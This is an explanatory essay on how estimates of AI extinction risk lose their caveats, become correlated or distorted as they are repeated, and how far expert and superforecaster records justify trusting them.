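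An information cascade can form when people copy each other's conclusions. For example, suppose an urn holds red and blue balls, and two-thirds of them are one colour. People take turns to draw one ball in private, put it back, and announce which colour they think is more common. The first two both draw red and say "red". The third draws blue, but she can work out that the other two drew red, so the evidence favours red by two to one and she should say "red" as well. The fourth person learns nothing from her announcement, because she would have said "red" whichever colour she drew. He and everyone after him are therefore in the same position as she was, and a hundred people could say "red" on the evidence of two draws. If most of the balls are actually blue, there is a one-in-nine chance that the first two people both draw red and everyone after them wrongly says "red".

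Each person in this story makes the best use of what she knows, but her private evidence stops reaching the others. Public estimates of AI risk reveal more of that evidence than the guesses about the urn do, because people can give a percentage instead of one of two answers, and many publish their reasons. The risk of a cascade is greatest when someone adopts a number without the argument for it.

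### Anchors and expert opinion

Numbers can also influence people who don't intend to defer to anyone. People who have just seen a number tend to give an answer closer to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Someone who reads a table full of estimates around 10% and 20% before thinking about AI may settle on a similar estimate, even if she learned nothing from it.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an experiment by Katja Grace and Nathan Young on members of the American public. Grace and Young asked participants how likely very advanced AI, if developed, is to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Each participant then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was, and answered the question again. Ten of the texts were arguments of the kind collected in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*,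 including one that experts are worried. The eleventh, a control, argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

In the first of four rounds, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their probability while seven raised it. Grace and Young then removed the counterarguments. In the main round, with 500 people, 20% raised their answer, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3%.

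The text about expert opinion was the least effective at raising people's estimates, behind even the one about music, even though campaigners often appeal to worried experts. A commenter on the AI Impacts post suggested an explanation. The text said that experts gave human extinction a "substantial" probability, "e.g. 5%". Before reading anything, participants had given a median of 11% and an average of 24%, so most of them probably learned that experts were *less* worried than they were, and may have moved towards the 5%.

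This fits anchoring and sensible deference equally well, since someone who says 24% and then hears that specialists say 5% has a good reason to lower their estimate. The experiment is also weak evidence for either explanation. Only about 45 people read each text in the main round, and Grace calls the poll "small and scrappy". One participant rated an argument four out of five for compellingness and then cut their probability from 26% to zero.

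The clearest result was that people who clicked a button for a range gave substantially lower probabilities from the start than people who typed a number or moved a slider. Young's explanation is that buttons for "<1%" and "1–5%" made small answers seem more acceptable. If the answer format alone can change the figures that much, differences of a few percentage points between people in Wikipedia's table don't mean much, because those people answered in many different formats.

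### How much 39 estimates are worth

There is a formula for how much evidence is lost when estimates are not independent. Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity and their errors are typically the same size. Let *r* be the average correlation between two people's errors, which is 0 if one person's error tells you nothing about another's and 1 if everyone makes the same error. If σ² is the variance of one person's error, the variance of the error in the group's average is

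(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With *m* independent people it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 39 estimates with a correlation r of 0.5 between each pair, the effective number of independent estimates is 39/20, or about two. Adding more people hardly helps, because this number cannot exceed 1/r, which is two here.

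| Average correlation | 39 estimates are worth | 1,000 estimates are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The 0.5 is an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation. Measuring it would require knowing how wrong each person is, and so what the right answer is. The 39 estimates in Wikipedia's table differ widely, but their errors could still be highly correlated, because a mistaken assumption shared by everyone would move all the estimates in the same direction and leave the gaps between them unchanged.

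The other assumptions are also doubtful here. Legg, Irving and Ord were not estimating the same quantity, and a researcher who has studied the question for ten years probably makes smaller errors than someone who answered on the spot. The formula covers only the accuracy of the average. If one person copied another's number but has a different argument for it, a reader still has two arguments to examine.

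Shendruk rejects averaging altogether, saying it turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". She is right if none of the people listed knows anything relevant, since averaging cancels individual errors but can't supply knowledge that nobody has. If some of them know something, the average can be more accurate than a typical guess on the list, though by much less than one would expect from 39 names.

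### Who gets into the list

The 39 people in the table are not a random sample of any group. Each is there because they said something in public that can be read as a number, and an editor noticed it and found a source. The table includes two technology journalists, a live streamer and a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. It leaves out the many researchers who have never given a number, including those who think any number would be meaningless. LeCun is included even though, as Axios reported, he told interviewers that any guess is a wild guess.

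Kruel's interviews, which supplied Legg's row, also produced some very low estimates. Nils Nilsson, a Stanford AI pioneer, gave extinction from AI a 0.01% chance this century. Another respondent's answer for one kind of badly made AI was less than 10⁻²⁰, a probability so small that it is hard to see what could justify it. Neither answer is in the table. The omissions may not reflect bias, since Legg became far more prominent after 2011 and encyclopedia editors naturally look for famous names.

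Editors also remove people. An August 2025 copy of the table on the site Sizzltek includes Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, at 0%, the forecaster Eli Lifland at about 35–40%, and Paul Crowley of Anthropic at more than 80%. Editors had removed all three by December 2026. Someone who compared the two versions to see whether experts had become more worried would partly be measuring these deletions.

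People who do give a number may adjust it for their audience. One commenter under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, tended to understate the risk in public. The commenter's example was Karnofsky, who in 2016 gave transformative AI a chance of "at least 10%" within 20 years. That is a lower bound, so his actual estimate could have been much higher. In the thread that Zeteo reproduced, Coxon similarly claimed that executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express more fear in private.

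Publicity encourages the opposite distortion, because an estimate that differs from other people's gets more attention. Yampolskiy got a headline for his estimate of 99.999999%, and he probably would not have got one for agreeing with Musk.

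## Why do conditions and caveats disappear as a number is passed on?

Most research on how claims change as people repeat them is about subjects other than AI, including carrion-eating bees, a muscle disease, an antibacterial chemical and nuclear power. But the changes look much like what happened to Christiano's and Hubinger's estimates. A researcher makes a claim with a hedge, such as "may" or "I personally think", and someone later repeats the claim without the hedge.

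### How magazines drop the hedges

*Accommodating Science* (Fahnestock, 1986) compared research papers in the journal Science with short articles about the same work in a popular magazine from the same publisher. In one paper, a biologist described a tropical bee that eats dead animals. He wrote that the bees "appear to" break down flesh with a secretion, and that their movements suggested they pass the food to other workers in the nest. The magazine reported both as facts. It also called the bee the only species that can't carry pollen, which he had not claimed.

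A more serious case involved a 1980 report by the psychologists Camilla Benbow and Julian Stanley, which said that seven years of testing for mathematically gifted children had found far more boys than girls. They wrote "We favor the hypothesis that" differences in achievement "result from superior male mathematical ability", and added that their data were "consistent with numerous alternative hypotheses". Newsweek quoted the first sentence accurately but started after the word "that", and presented the rest as Benbow and Stanley's conclusion. A reporter could do the same to Hubinger by starting the quotation after "I personally think".

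Fahnestock explains such changes mainly by the writer's purpose. Researchers have to convince specialists that an observation is real, and they hedge to protect themselves from criticism. Magazine writers have to convince everyone else that the observation matters, usually by presenting it as amazing or useful. That is hard to do when the hedges suggest it might not be true.

Fahnestock also argues that the public moves quickly past whether something happened to later questions, such as what anyone should do about it, even when a writer has kept the hedges. Ancient teachers of rhetoric listed these questions in the order a trial has to settle them. Ted Lieu and Darren Jones were already dealing with what to do when they used Hubinger's estimate to argue for a law and a treaty.

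Scientists themselves also drop hedges when they talk to reporters. One researcher told a magazine that hibernating bears turn a waste product in their blood into protein, a claim that wasn't in his published paper. Many estimates of p(doom), including Christiano's "50/50", also come from interviews.

Fahnestock selected her pairs of articles and didn't count how often hedges survived, so her examples are good evidence of how hedges get lost, but not of how common the loss is.

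### Statements that become facts

The sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar described a similar change among scientists in their 1979 book *Laboratory Life*, which sorts statements into five types by how certain they sound. The table applies Fahnestock's summary of their scale to an invented claim about AI.

| Type | Wording | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open speculation | "One might speculate that AI could kill everyone." |
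| 2 | A hedge that draws attention to the evidence | "There is some evidence that the risk is about 10%." |
| 3 | A weaker hedge, such as naming a source | "A researcher recently put the risk at 10%." |
| 4 | A plain statement of fact | "The risk is 10%." |
| 5 | Knowledge taken for granted | Nobody mentions it unless an outsider asks. |

In Latour and Woolgar's account, scientists turn a statement into a fact by negotiating over it until they stop qualifying it. According to *Laboratory Life* (2009), a TU Delft course summary, no traces of the original theoretical statement then remain. Dropping the caveats can be reasonable, as when textbooks describe the structure of DNA without hedging because decades of evidence support it. But no new evidence about extinction appeared between Hubinger's post and the headlines two days later.

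Removing the hedge also distorts a subjective probability more than a claim about bees. A biologist can still check the claim "The bees digest flesh with an enzyme", but a reader can't tell from "The risk is 10%" that the number is one person's belief.

Fahnestock warns that wording is an imperfect guide to certainty. When James Watson and Francis Crick wrote that it had "not escaped our notice" that their structure for DNA suggested a way of copying genes, other scientists immediately understood how large a claim this was. People inside an AI company may likewise understand how large a claim "10%" is.

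### How citations can create a fact

Readers might assume that somebody has checked a claim with several citations. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, followed the citations behind one medical claim to see what supported it. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, is also produced by muscle fibres and damages them in a disease called inclusion body myositis. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations supporting their statements about it.

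Ten of the papers contained the important original data. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, or about 50 each, while the six received about two each. Greenberg found major technical weaknesses in the four, such as a failure to count how many muscle fibres were affected, so better quality doesn't seem to explain the gap. Later writers ignored the other six, although nobody had published a rebuttal of them.

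Reviews that contained no new data then spread the claim. Greenberg counted citation paths, chains in which each paper cites the next, and found that 63% of them passed through a single review. A later author could find dozens of papers supporting the claim and not notice that they all depended on a few experiments.

Some citations also changed the claim. One laboratory had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited this work but stated as fact that the deposits come before another kind of damage. Greenberg found 37 citations for versions of this idea, nine of them to papers that contained nothing about the order of events. Another study found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three papers cited it as confirmation.

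Citations for the claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction similarly lead to a real survey, but the survey question also covered disempowerment.

Greenberg's case is probably extreme. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports the same pattern in 51 studies of lung surgery for patients whose bowel cancer had spread, where one article questioning the operation received only two citations. But *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects*, a study of papers on the chemical bisphenol A, found a much smaller imbalance. Papers that reported harm were 1.5 times more likely to be cited than those that didn't. Both follow-ups examine which papers people cite, so they don't measure how often a citation removes a hedge.

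### Passing on a risk in conversation

People have to rely on memory in conversation, whereas someone who cites a paper can reread it. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied how information about a risk changes as people pass it on in conversation. They set up 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read press articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, and then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on.

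The researchers identified 61 pieces of information across all the conversations. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 of them, 13 reached the next conversation, and only three reached the end, all distorted. People along the way introduced seven new pieces, two of which survived. Different chains lost different pieces. On average, 53% of the pieces in one chain's first message were missing from another's, and by the tenth position this had risen to 87%.

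People lost the most information in the first two steps. After that, each remaining piece had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each step. The researchers found no significant differences between the categories of information they compared, so caveats may disappear simply because most details do.

An estimate could lose important details after a few retellings even if nobody wants to exaggerate it. Suppose a probability comes with four details: the event, the period, the condition and the person who gave it. If each detail independently has a 20% chance of being dropped whenever someone repeats the estimate, the chance that all four remain is 0.8⁴, or 41%, after one retelling and 0.8¹², or about 7%, after three. The 20% comes from conversations about triclosan, so this calculation is only an illustration.

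Alarm survived better than information. The number of positive and negative sentences about triclosan fell along the chains, but the positive ones disappeared faster, so the messages became more negative overall. People who thought triclosan was riskier tended to keep more of the negative sentences and fewer of the positive ones, though this correlation was weak (0.25). They were also influenced by what they heard, and Moussaïd and colleagues modelled this with a simple formula:

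α = α₀ + s(σ − α₀)

Here α₀ is how risky a person thinks triclosan is before the conversation, on a scale from 0 to 1, and α is her opinion afterwards. σ is the negative share of the positive and negative statements she hears, and s is how strongly they influence her, which was about 0.45 in the experiment. Someone who starts at 0.6 and hears a message that is 80% negative would move to 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.2, or 0.69. She then slants the message she passes to the next person towards her new opinion.

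In computer simulations of longer chains, even a balanced message usually became extreme, growing more alarming in worried groups and more reassuring in unworried ones. This might explain why the same estimate of AI risk could become a prediction of doom among campaigners and a joke among sceptics, though the researchers didn't test that.

### When people can check the original

Three years later Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, ran a similar experiment with written messages. They put 154 people into 14 chains. Half the chains passed on information about nuclear energy and half about food additives, starting from articles with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. Messages about nuclear energy became more negative along the chain, but the change for food additives was not statistically significant.

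Psychologists call nuclear accidents a dread risk, a risk that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary, deadly and catastrophic. Human extinction fits this description at least as well, so the nuclear chains are probably a better guide to conversations about AI than the chains about triclosan or food additives.

Jagiello and Hills also tested whether people could repair a distorted message. At the sixth position, they split each chain into two branches. The next person saw only the previous message in one branch, but also read the original articles in the other. Reading the articles reduced the distortion rate from 61% to 20%. People who read them also introduced many more new statements, as expected if they were restoring what others had left out.

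People who saw the original still wrote messages about nuclear energy that were much more negative than those at the start of the chains. Jagiello and Hills found no significant difference between the branches and concluded that seeing the original didn't reduce the bias. But each branch had only seven people at that point in the nuclear chains, so Jagiello and Hills could easily have missed a moderate effect. People who knew more about the subject beforehand passed on less negativity and changed their own opinions less.

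*Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* found that the effect can also depend on whether people are under stress. But the finding about access to the original is more useful for keeping an estimate accurate. It is also consistent with the mostly accurate coverage of Hubinger, whose short post reporters could copy.

### Three in a million

A probability of extinction lost its context long before anyone estimated p(doom). In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. The heat could make nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy, and the reaction might then spread through the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, another member of the group, recalled in a 1991 interview that he did some calculations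 and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

The number comes from a 1959 article in The American Weekly, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. In the passage quoted by Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck reports Compton saying he would not have proceeded if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million. She then wrote that calculation "proved the figures slightly less". Three in a million was therefore the highest risk Compton would accept, and the passage gives no exact figure for the actual risk.

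In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited Buck's figure in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists to warn that a nuclear explosion might destroy the planet. Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. He also thought Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton.

The number then changed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, a 2015 post on a Scientific American blog in which Horgan published the 1991 interview with Bethe. In an addendum, Horgan wrote that Compton had calculated the odds to be "slightly less" than one in *three million*, which is nine times smaller than three in a million (about one in 333,000). The error remained when Horgan (2023) updated the post as *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, although both versions also report that Bethe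 rejected the whole idea.

The figure entered the debate about AI in 2025, when Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and prominent campaigner for AI safety, and three students proposed that people should calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The blog post *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) reproduces part of a news report on the proposal. The report gives Compton's odds as "slightly less" than one in three million, in a sentence that matches Horgan's almost word for word. The mistake probably came from Horgan's blog, directly or through another writer.

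| Source | What it gives as Compton's figure |
|---|---|
| Buck, 1959 | A limit of about three in a million, with the calculated risk "slightly less" |
| Dudley, 1975 | Three in a million, citing Buck |
| Horgan, 2015 and 2023 | A calculated risk "slightly less" than one in three million |
| News report on Tegmark, 2025 | The same as Horgan |

Some later accounts are correct, such as Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, which gives three in a million as Compton's limit and attributes it to Buck's article. The case only partly supports *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, which argues that academics' citation habits hinder attempts to correct an established myth. Compton's number was still circulating decades after Bethe corrected it, but Horgan spread the number and the correction together.

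### What is still disputed about the Compton figure

Physicists agree that an atomic bomb can't ignite the atmosphere. A 1946 report by three Manhattan Project scientists found that hot air would always lose more energy as radiation than the reactions produced. Teller had another group redo the calculations in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and they reached essentially the same conclusion. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 200 million megatons and 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as seawater contains.

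How worried people were in 1945 is less certain. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan added to his 2023 post, suspects that Bethe had grown sick of the question and played down the remaining concern. Wellerstein notes that the 1946 report put energy losses at only about 1.6 times the gains at the most dangerous temperature. The report treats this margin as uncomfortably low given the unknowns, though no weapon then being considered could have heated the air that much.

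It is also unclear whether Compton ever had a probability. Buck paraphrased him 14 years after the test, and Bethe later gave two different explanations for what she wrote. In his reply to Dudley, Bethe blamed Buck for misunderstanding Compton. In 1991, Bethe said that Compton hadn't seen the calculations and was still worried when Buck interviewed him.

If the second explanation is right, three in a million could have been close to the probability Compton actually gave to ignition. Bethe's statement that ignition was impossible wouldn't contradict this. If Compton hadn't seen the calculations, he could reasonably have been unsure, and even someone who had seen them could wonder whether they contained a mistake.

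Tegmark's constant has similar problems. The news report defines it as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, but gives his result as a 90% chance that highly advanced AI would "pose an existential threat". An AI could pose a threat without escaping, and both descriptions assume the AI has been built. The comparison with Compton also makes the estimate sound more like physics than it is. The scientists of 1946 could compare energy gains with losses and deliberately overstate the danger wherever they were unsure, but no agreed equations describe how an AI would escape.

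### Applying these findings to AI estimates

None of the experiments or citation studies used an estimate of AI risk, but they show that caveats can disappear without anyone lying. The causes they point to, such as limited memory or a writer's need to interest readers, are not specific to bees or triclosan, so estimates of AI risk probably lose their caveats too.

The experiments only suggest that AI estimates become more alarming as people repeat them. They counted positive and negative statements, so they don't show whether people tend to raise a percentage, lower it or remember it correctly. In the coverage of Hubinger, some changes made his estimate sound milder. Those reports weren't a random sample, so the share that kept each detail may not be typical.

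Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily. They could set up chains like Jagiello and Hills', give Hubinger's two posts to the first person in each, and ask everyone to write down the estimate before passing on a message. They could then count how many people at each position still included the ten years, the "more than" and the low risk from present models.

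## How accurate are individual experts on existential risk?

Humanity's survival would tell us little about which forecasts of extinction were right, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score them. The blogger Scott Alexander made this point in *The Extinction Tournament* about two groups of forecasters, one of which gave extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of 3%, and the other about 0.4%. If you start out thinking the two numbers are equally likely to be right, and humanity is still here in 2100, your confidence in the second group should rise from 50% to only about 50.7%, because the first group gave survival a 97% probability and the second 99.6%.

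Estimates with short time horizons have the same problem. Christiano gave a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years, a period that ends in autumn 2029. If nothing has happened by then, someone who began with equal confidence in his 15% and a rival's 1% should raise their confidence in the rival's estimate from 50% to only 54%. We can't measure how often such disasters happen because we have only one Earth to observe.

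All the evidence about accuracy is therefore indirect. Most of it comes from asking the same people, or people like them, questions whose answers eventually become known.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Alexander's two groups took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams with others from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at another team's forecasts and arguments.

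The organisers offered prizes for good written arguments and rewarded accuracy on questions that would have answers within a few years. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and whoever predicted this best got the highest score. This gives people a reason to think carefully about the distant future, but it rewards knowing what others believe, even if those beliefs are wrong.

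A post Hadshar wrote with the institute gives the median answers on AI. The tournament counted a human population below 5,000 as extinction.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
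| | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' 3% is the median of only 29 answers, because most of the 80 experts worked on other dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* puts the median estimate for extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters.

Four months of debate hardly changed these numbers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal report on the tournament, that "neither side materially moved the other's views". They note that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence impartially. It makes more sense if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon.

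Participants also gave more mundane explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions. He also hadn't noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with. Others recalled hastily written notes, teammates identified only by anonymous usernames, and feedback that arrived after they had forgotten their own reasoning.

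The failure to agree is evidence that some of the estimates are inaccurate. By the end, both groups had had the chance to hear much the same arguments, so the gap between their medians, 0.38% and 3%, probably doesn't come mainly from facts that only one side knew. The medians differ by a factor of about eight, so at least one must be off by a factor of nearly three (the square root of eight) from whatever number those arguments support. Individual answers differed far more. Among superforecasters who gave a figure above zero for extinction by 2100, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest, so at least one of those two people was wrong by a factor of more than 300,000. Even a proven forecaster who has spent months on the question can therefore give a number that is wildly wrong.

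### Who took part, and how they answered

The experts were not a random sample either. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common topic, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts but only 19% of the superforecasters had dropped out. Experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers may be unusually open to strange ideas, and so give higher estimates than other people in their field. The 3% figure comes from 29 such people, who gave their estimates in 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

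The institute also tested how the format of the question affected answers from members of the public. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they were asked for a percentage, and about one in 30 million when they were asked for odds and given examples of very unlikely events. An institute employee guessed that the format would affect the tournament's own participants less, because most of the experts had already formed opinions and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems plausible, but the effect is so large that even a small fraction of it would matter. An interviewer who asks Hinton for a percentage makes him less likely to give an answer like one in a million.

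Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well participants predict other people's forecasts, gave one hint about whose estimates to believe. The participants with the best scores gave lower risks than the rest. The median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top-scoring fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. Hadshar explains that superforecasters scored better mostly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their high scores may come more from knowing each other's views than from insight.

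Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. Someone who makes that mistake when adjusting an estimate towards their colleagues' opinions will adjust too little. Hinton's 10–20% is adjusted towards the opinions of people he knows, but nobody has checked whether he is right about what they believe.

### The first 38 answers

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how both groups did. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four questions about AI.

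| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who had also given the much lower extinction estimate, underestimated it more. This doesn't establish that the experts are probably right about extinction too, because they did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps people who work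 on a technology tend to expect a lot from it, which would explain why the experts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Underestimating the speed of AI progress also explains only a small part of the superforecasters' low number. After the tournament, the organisers asked for the probability of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence, AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median rose from 0.225% to 1%. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, so it was still six times as high. In May 2023, after GPT-4's release, the organisers called some of the forecasters back, and most of them didn't want to change their answers.

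The institute then compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their beliefs about long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants gave neither clearly higher nor clearly lower estimates than the least accurate quarter. This is a weak test, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued. Individual participants did no better than a rule that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. Such questions should favour people who expect little to happen, and those people might also give low extinction estimates, but participants with low estimates had no clear advantage.

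If someone with a p(doom) of 30% predicted last year's AI benchmarks well, that is evidence that they understand AI progress, but so far the tournament gives no reason to trust their 30% more. The results do favour groups over individuals, since the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. That is a large gain, though it came on questions that many people knew something about.

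### Forecasts of AI since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month, along with members of the public. *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project. Many of its questions concern the next year or two, so it is building a record much faster than the tournament could.

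That record again shows forecasters underestimating AI. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

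AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous hard problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for this kind of result. Todd himself had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off".

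One surprise proves little, since events with a 7% chance sometimes happen, but forecasters have repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well in other fields seem to fail there. He writes that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem that year. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's review of their own predictions, reports that one made in mid-January already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

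Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth yet. He also found that leaders of AI companies, whom people often accuse of hype, were only a little too optimistic. What they predicted for the next six months mostly happened within six to 18 months. This is some reason to take Amodei seriously on how fast AI will advance, but a much weaker reason to accept his 25% estimate, which also depends on how governments behave and whether society copes.

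At least one group of people worried about AI has also forecast fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Their median forecasts for 2025 were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks and too low by 20 percentage points on a test of hacking skills. They expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also greatly overestimated how many Americans would call technology their country's most important problem. They seem to have understood AI better than the public's reaction to it, and many arguments about extinction depend on both.

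Epoch AI didn't compare the worried group with unworried people, so its results can't show that worried people forecast more accurately. The closest comparison, with the LEAP panel, is rough. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, the worried group predicted a score of 40% for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, predicted only 32% for the end of 2026, and most of the panel predicted less than he did.

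LEAP has also asked about catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, assuming slow AI progress up to 2030. Assuming rapid progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, the median was 10%. Since the panel has so often underestimated AI, a reader who relies on these figures should probably give the rapid scenario more weight than the panellists would, which would move the overall estimate closer to 10%. But we can't tell from the panel's record whether 10% is the right figure for that scenario.

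For one question in the panel's first report, the institute had asked panellists to predict what the panel would later say, which is easy to confuse with asking what they thought would happen. The institute revised the report after readers pointed out the problem.

Records like these can test the parts of a famous estimate that concern the speed of AI progress. Bengio gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, and if he underestimated that speed, as most forecasters did, the number should be higher. No benchmark can test his belief that humanity has maybe a 50% chance of holding off a large-scale attack.

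### Tetlock's political experts

The best-known research on expert forecasts is older and concerns politics and economics rather than AI. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, so he began collecting their forecasts and waiting to see whether they came true (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* covers about 28,000 predictions by 284 people who commented or advised on these subjects for a living. They typically had to divide 100% probability among three possible futures, such as a country's economy growing faster, more slowly or at about the same rate.

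In Tetlock's study, the average expert was roughly as accurate as random guessing, and simple rules such as "the recent trend will continue" did better. Specialists had little or no advantage over well-informed people from other fields. Tetlock later complained that readers remembered his comparison with a dart-throwing chimpanzee and forgot his other findings. Experts beat chance fairly easily on questions about the next year, but their accuracy fell towards chance on questions three to five years ahead. Experts who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily, whom he called foxes, did better than chance. Hedgehogs, his name for experts who explained everything with one big idea, did worst on long-range forecasts in their own subjects.

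Tetlock also found that experts whom the media often consulted were more overconfident than their less prominent colleagues. Interviewers want clear, striking answers, and hedgehogs can supply them. This is the finding most relevant to lists of famous people's p(doom), because people get onto those lists by saying something quotable. By Tetlock's standards, Yampolskiy's 99.999999% and Andreessen's 0% are both warning signs, because each leaves almost no room for being wrong.

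It is uncertain how far Tetlock's findings apply to AI. Hinton and Bengio helped to create the technology they are talking about, while few of Tetlock's experts had helped to run the countries they made predictions about. But any estimate of the probability of extinction involves companies, governments and wars as well as neural networks, and Tetlock's experts did badly on those subjects.

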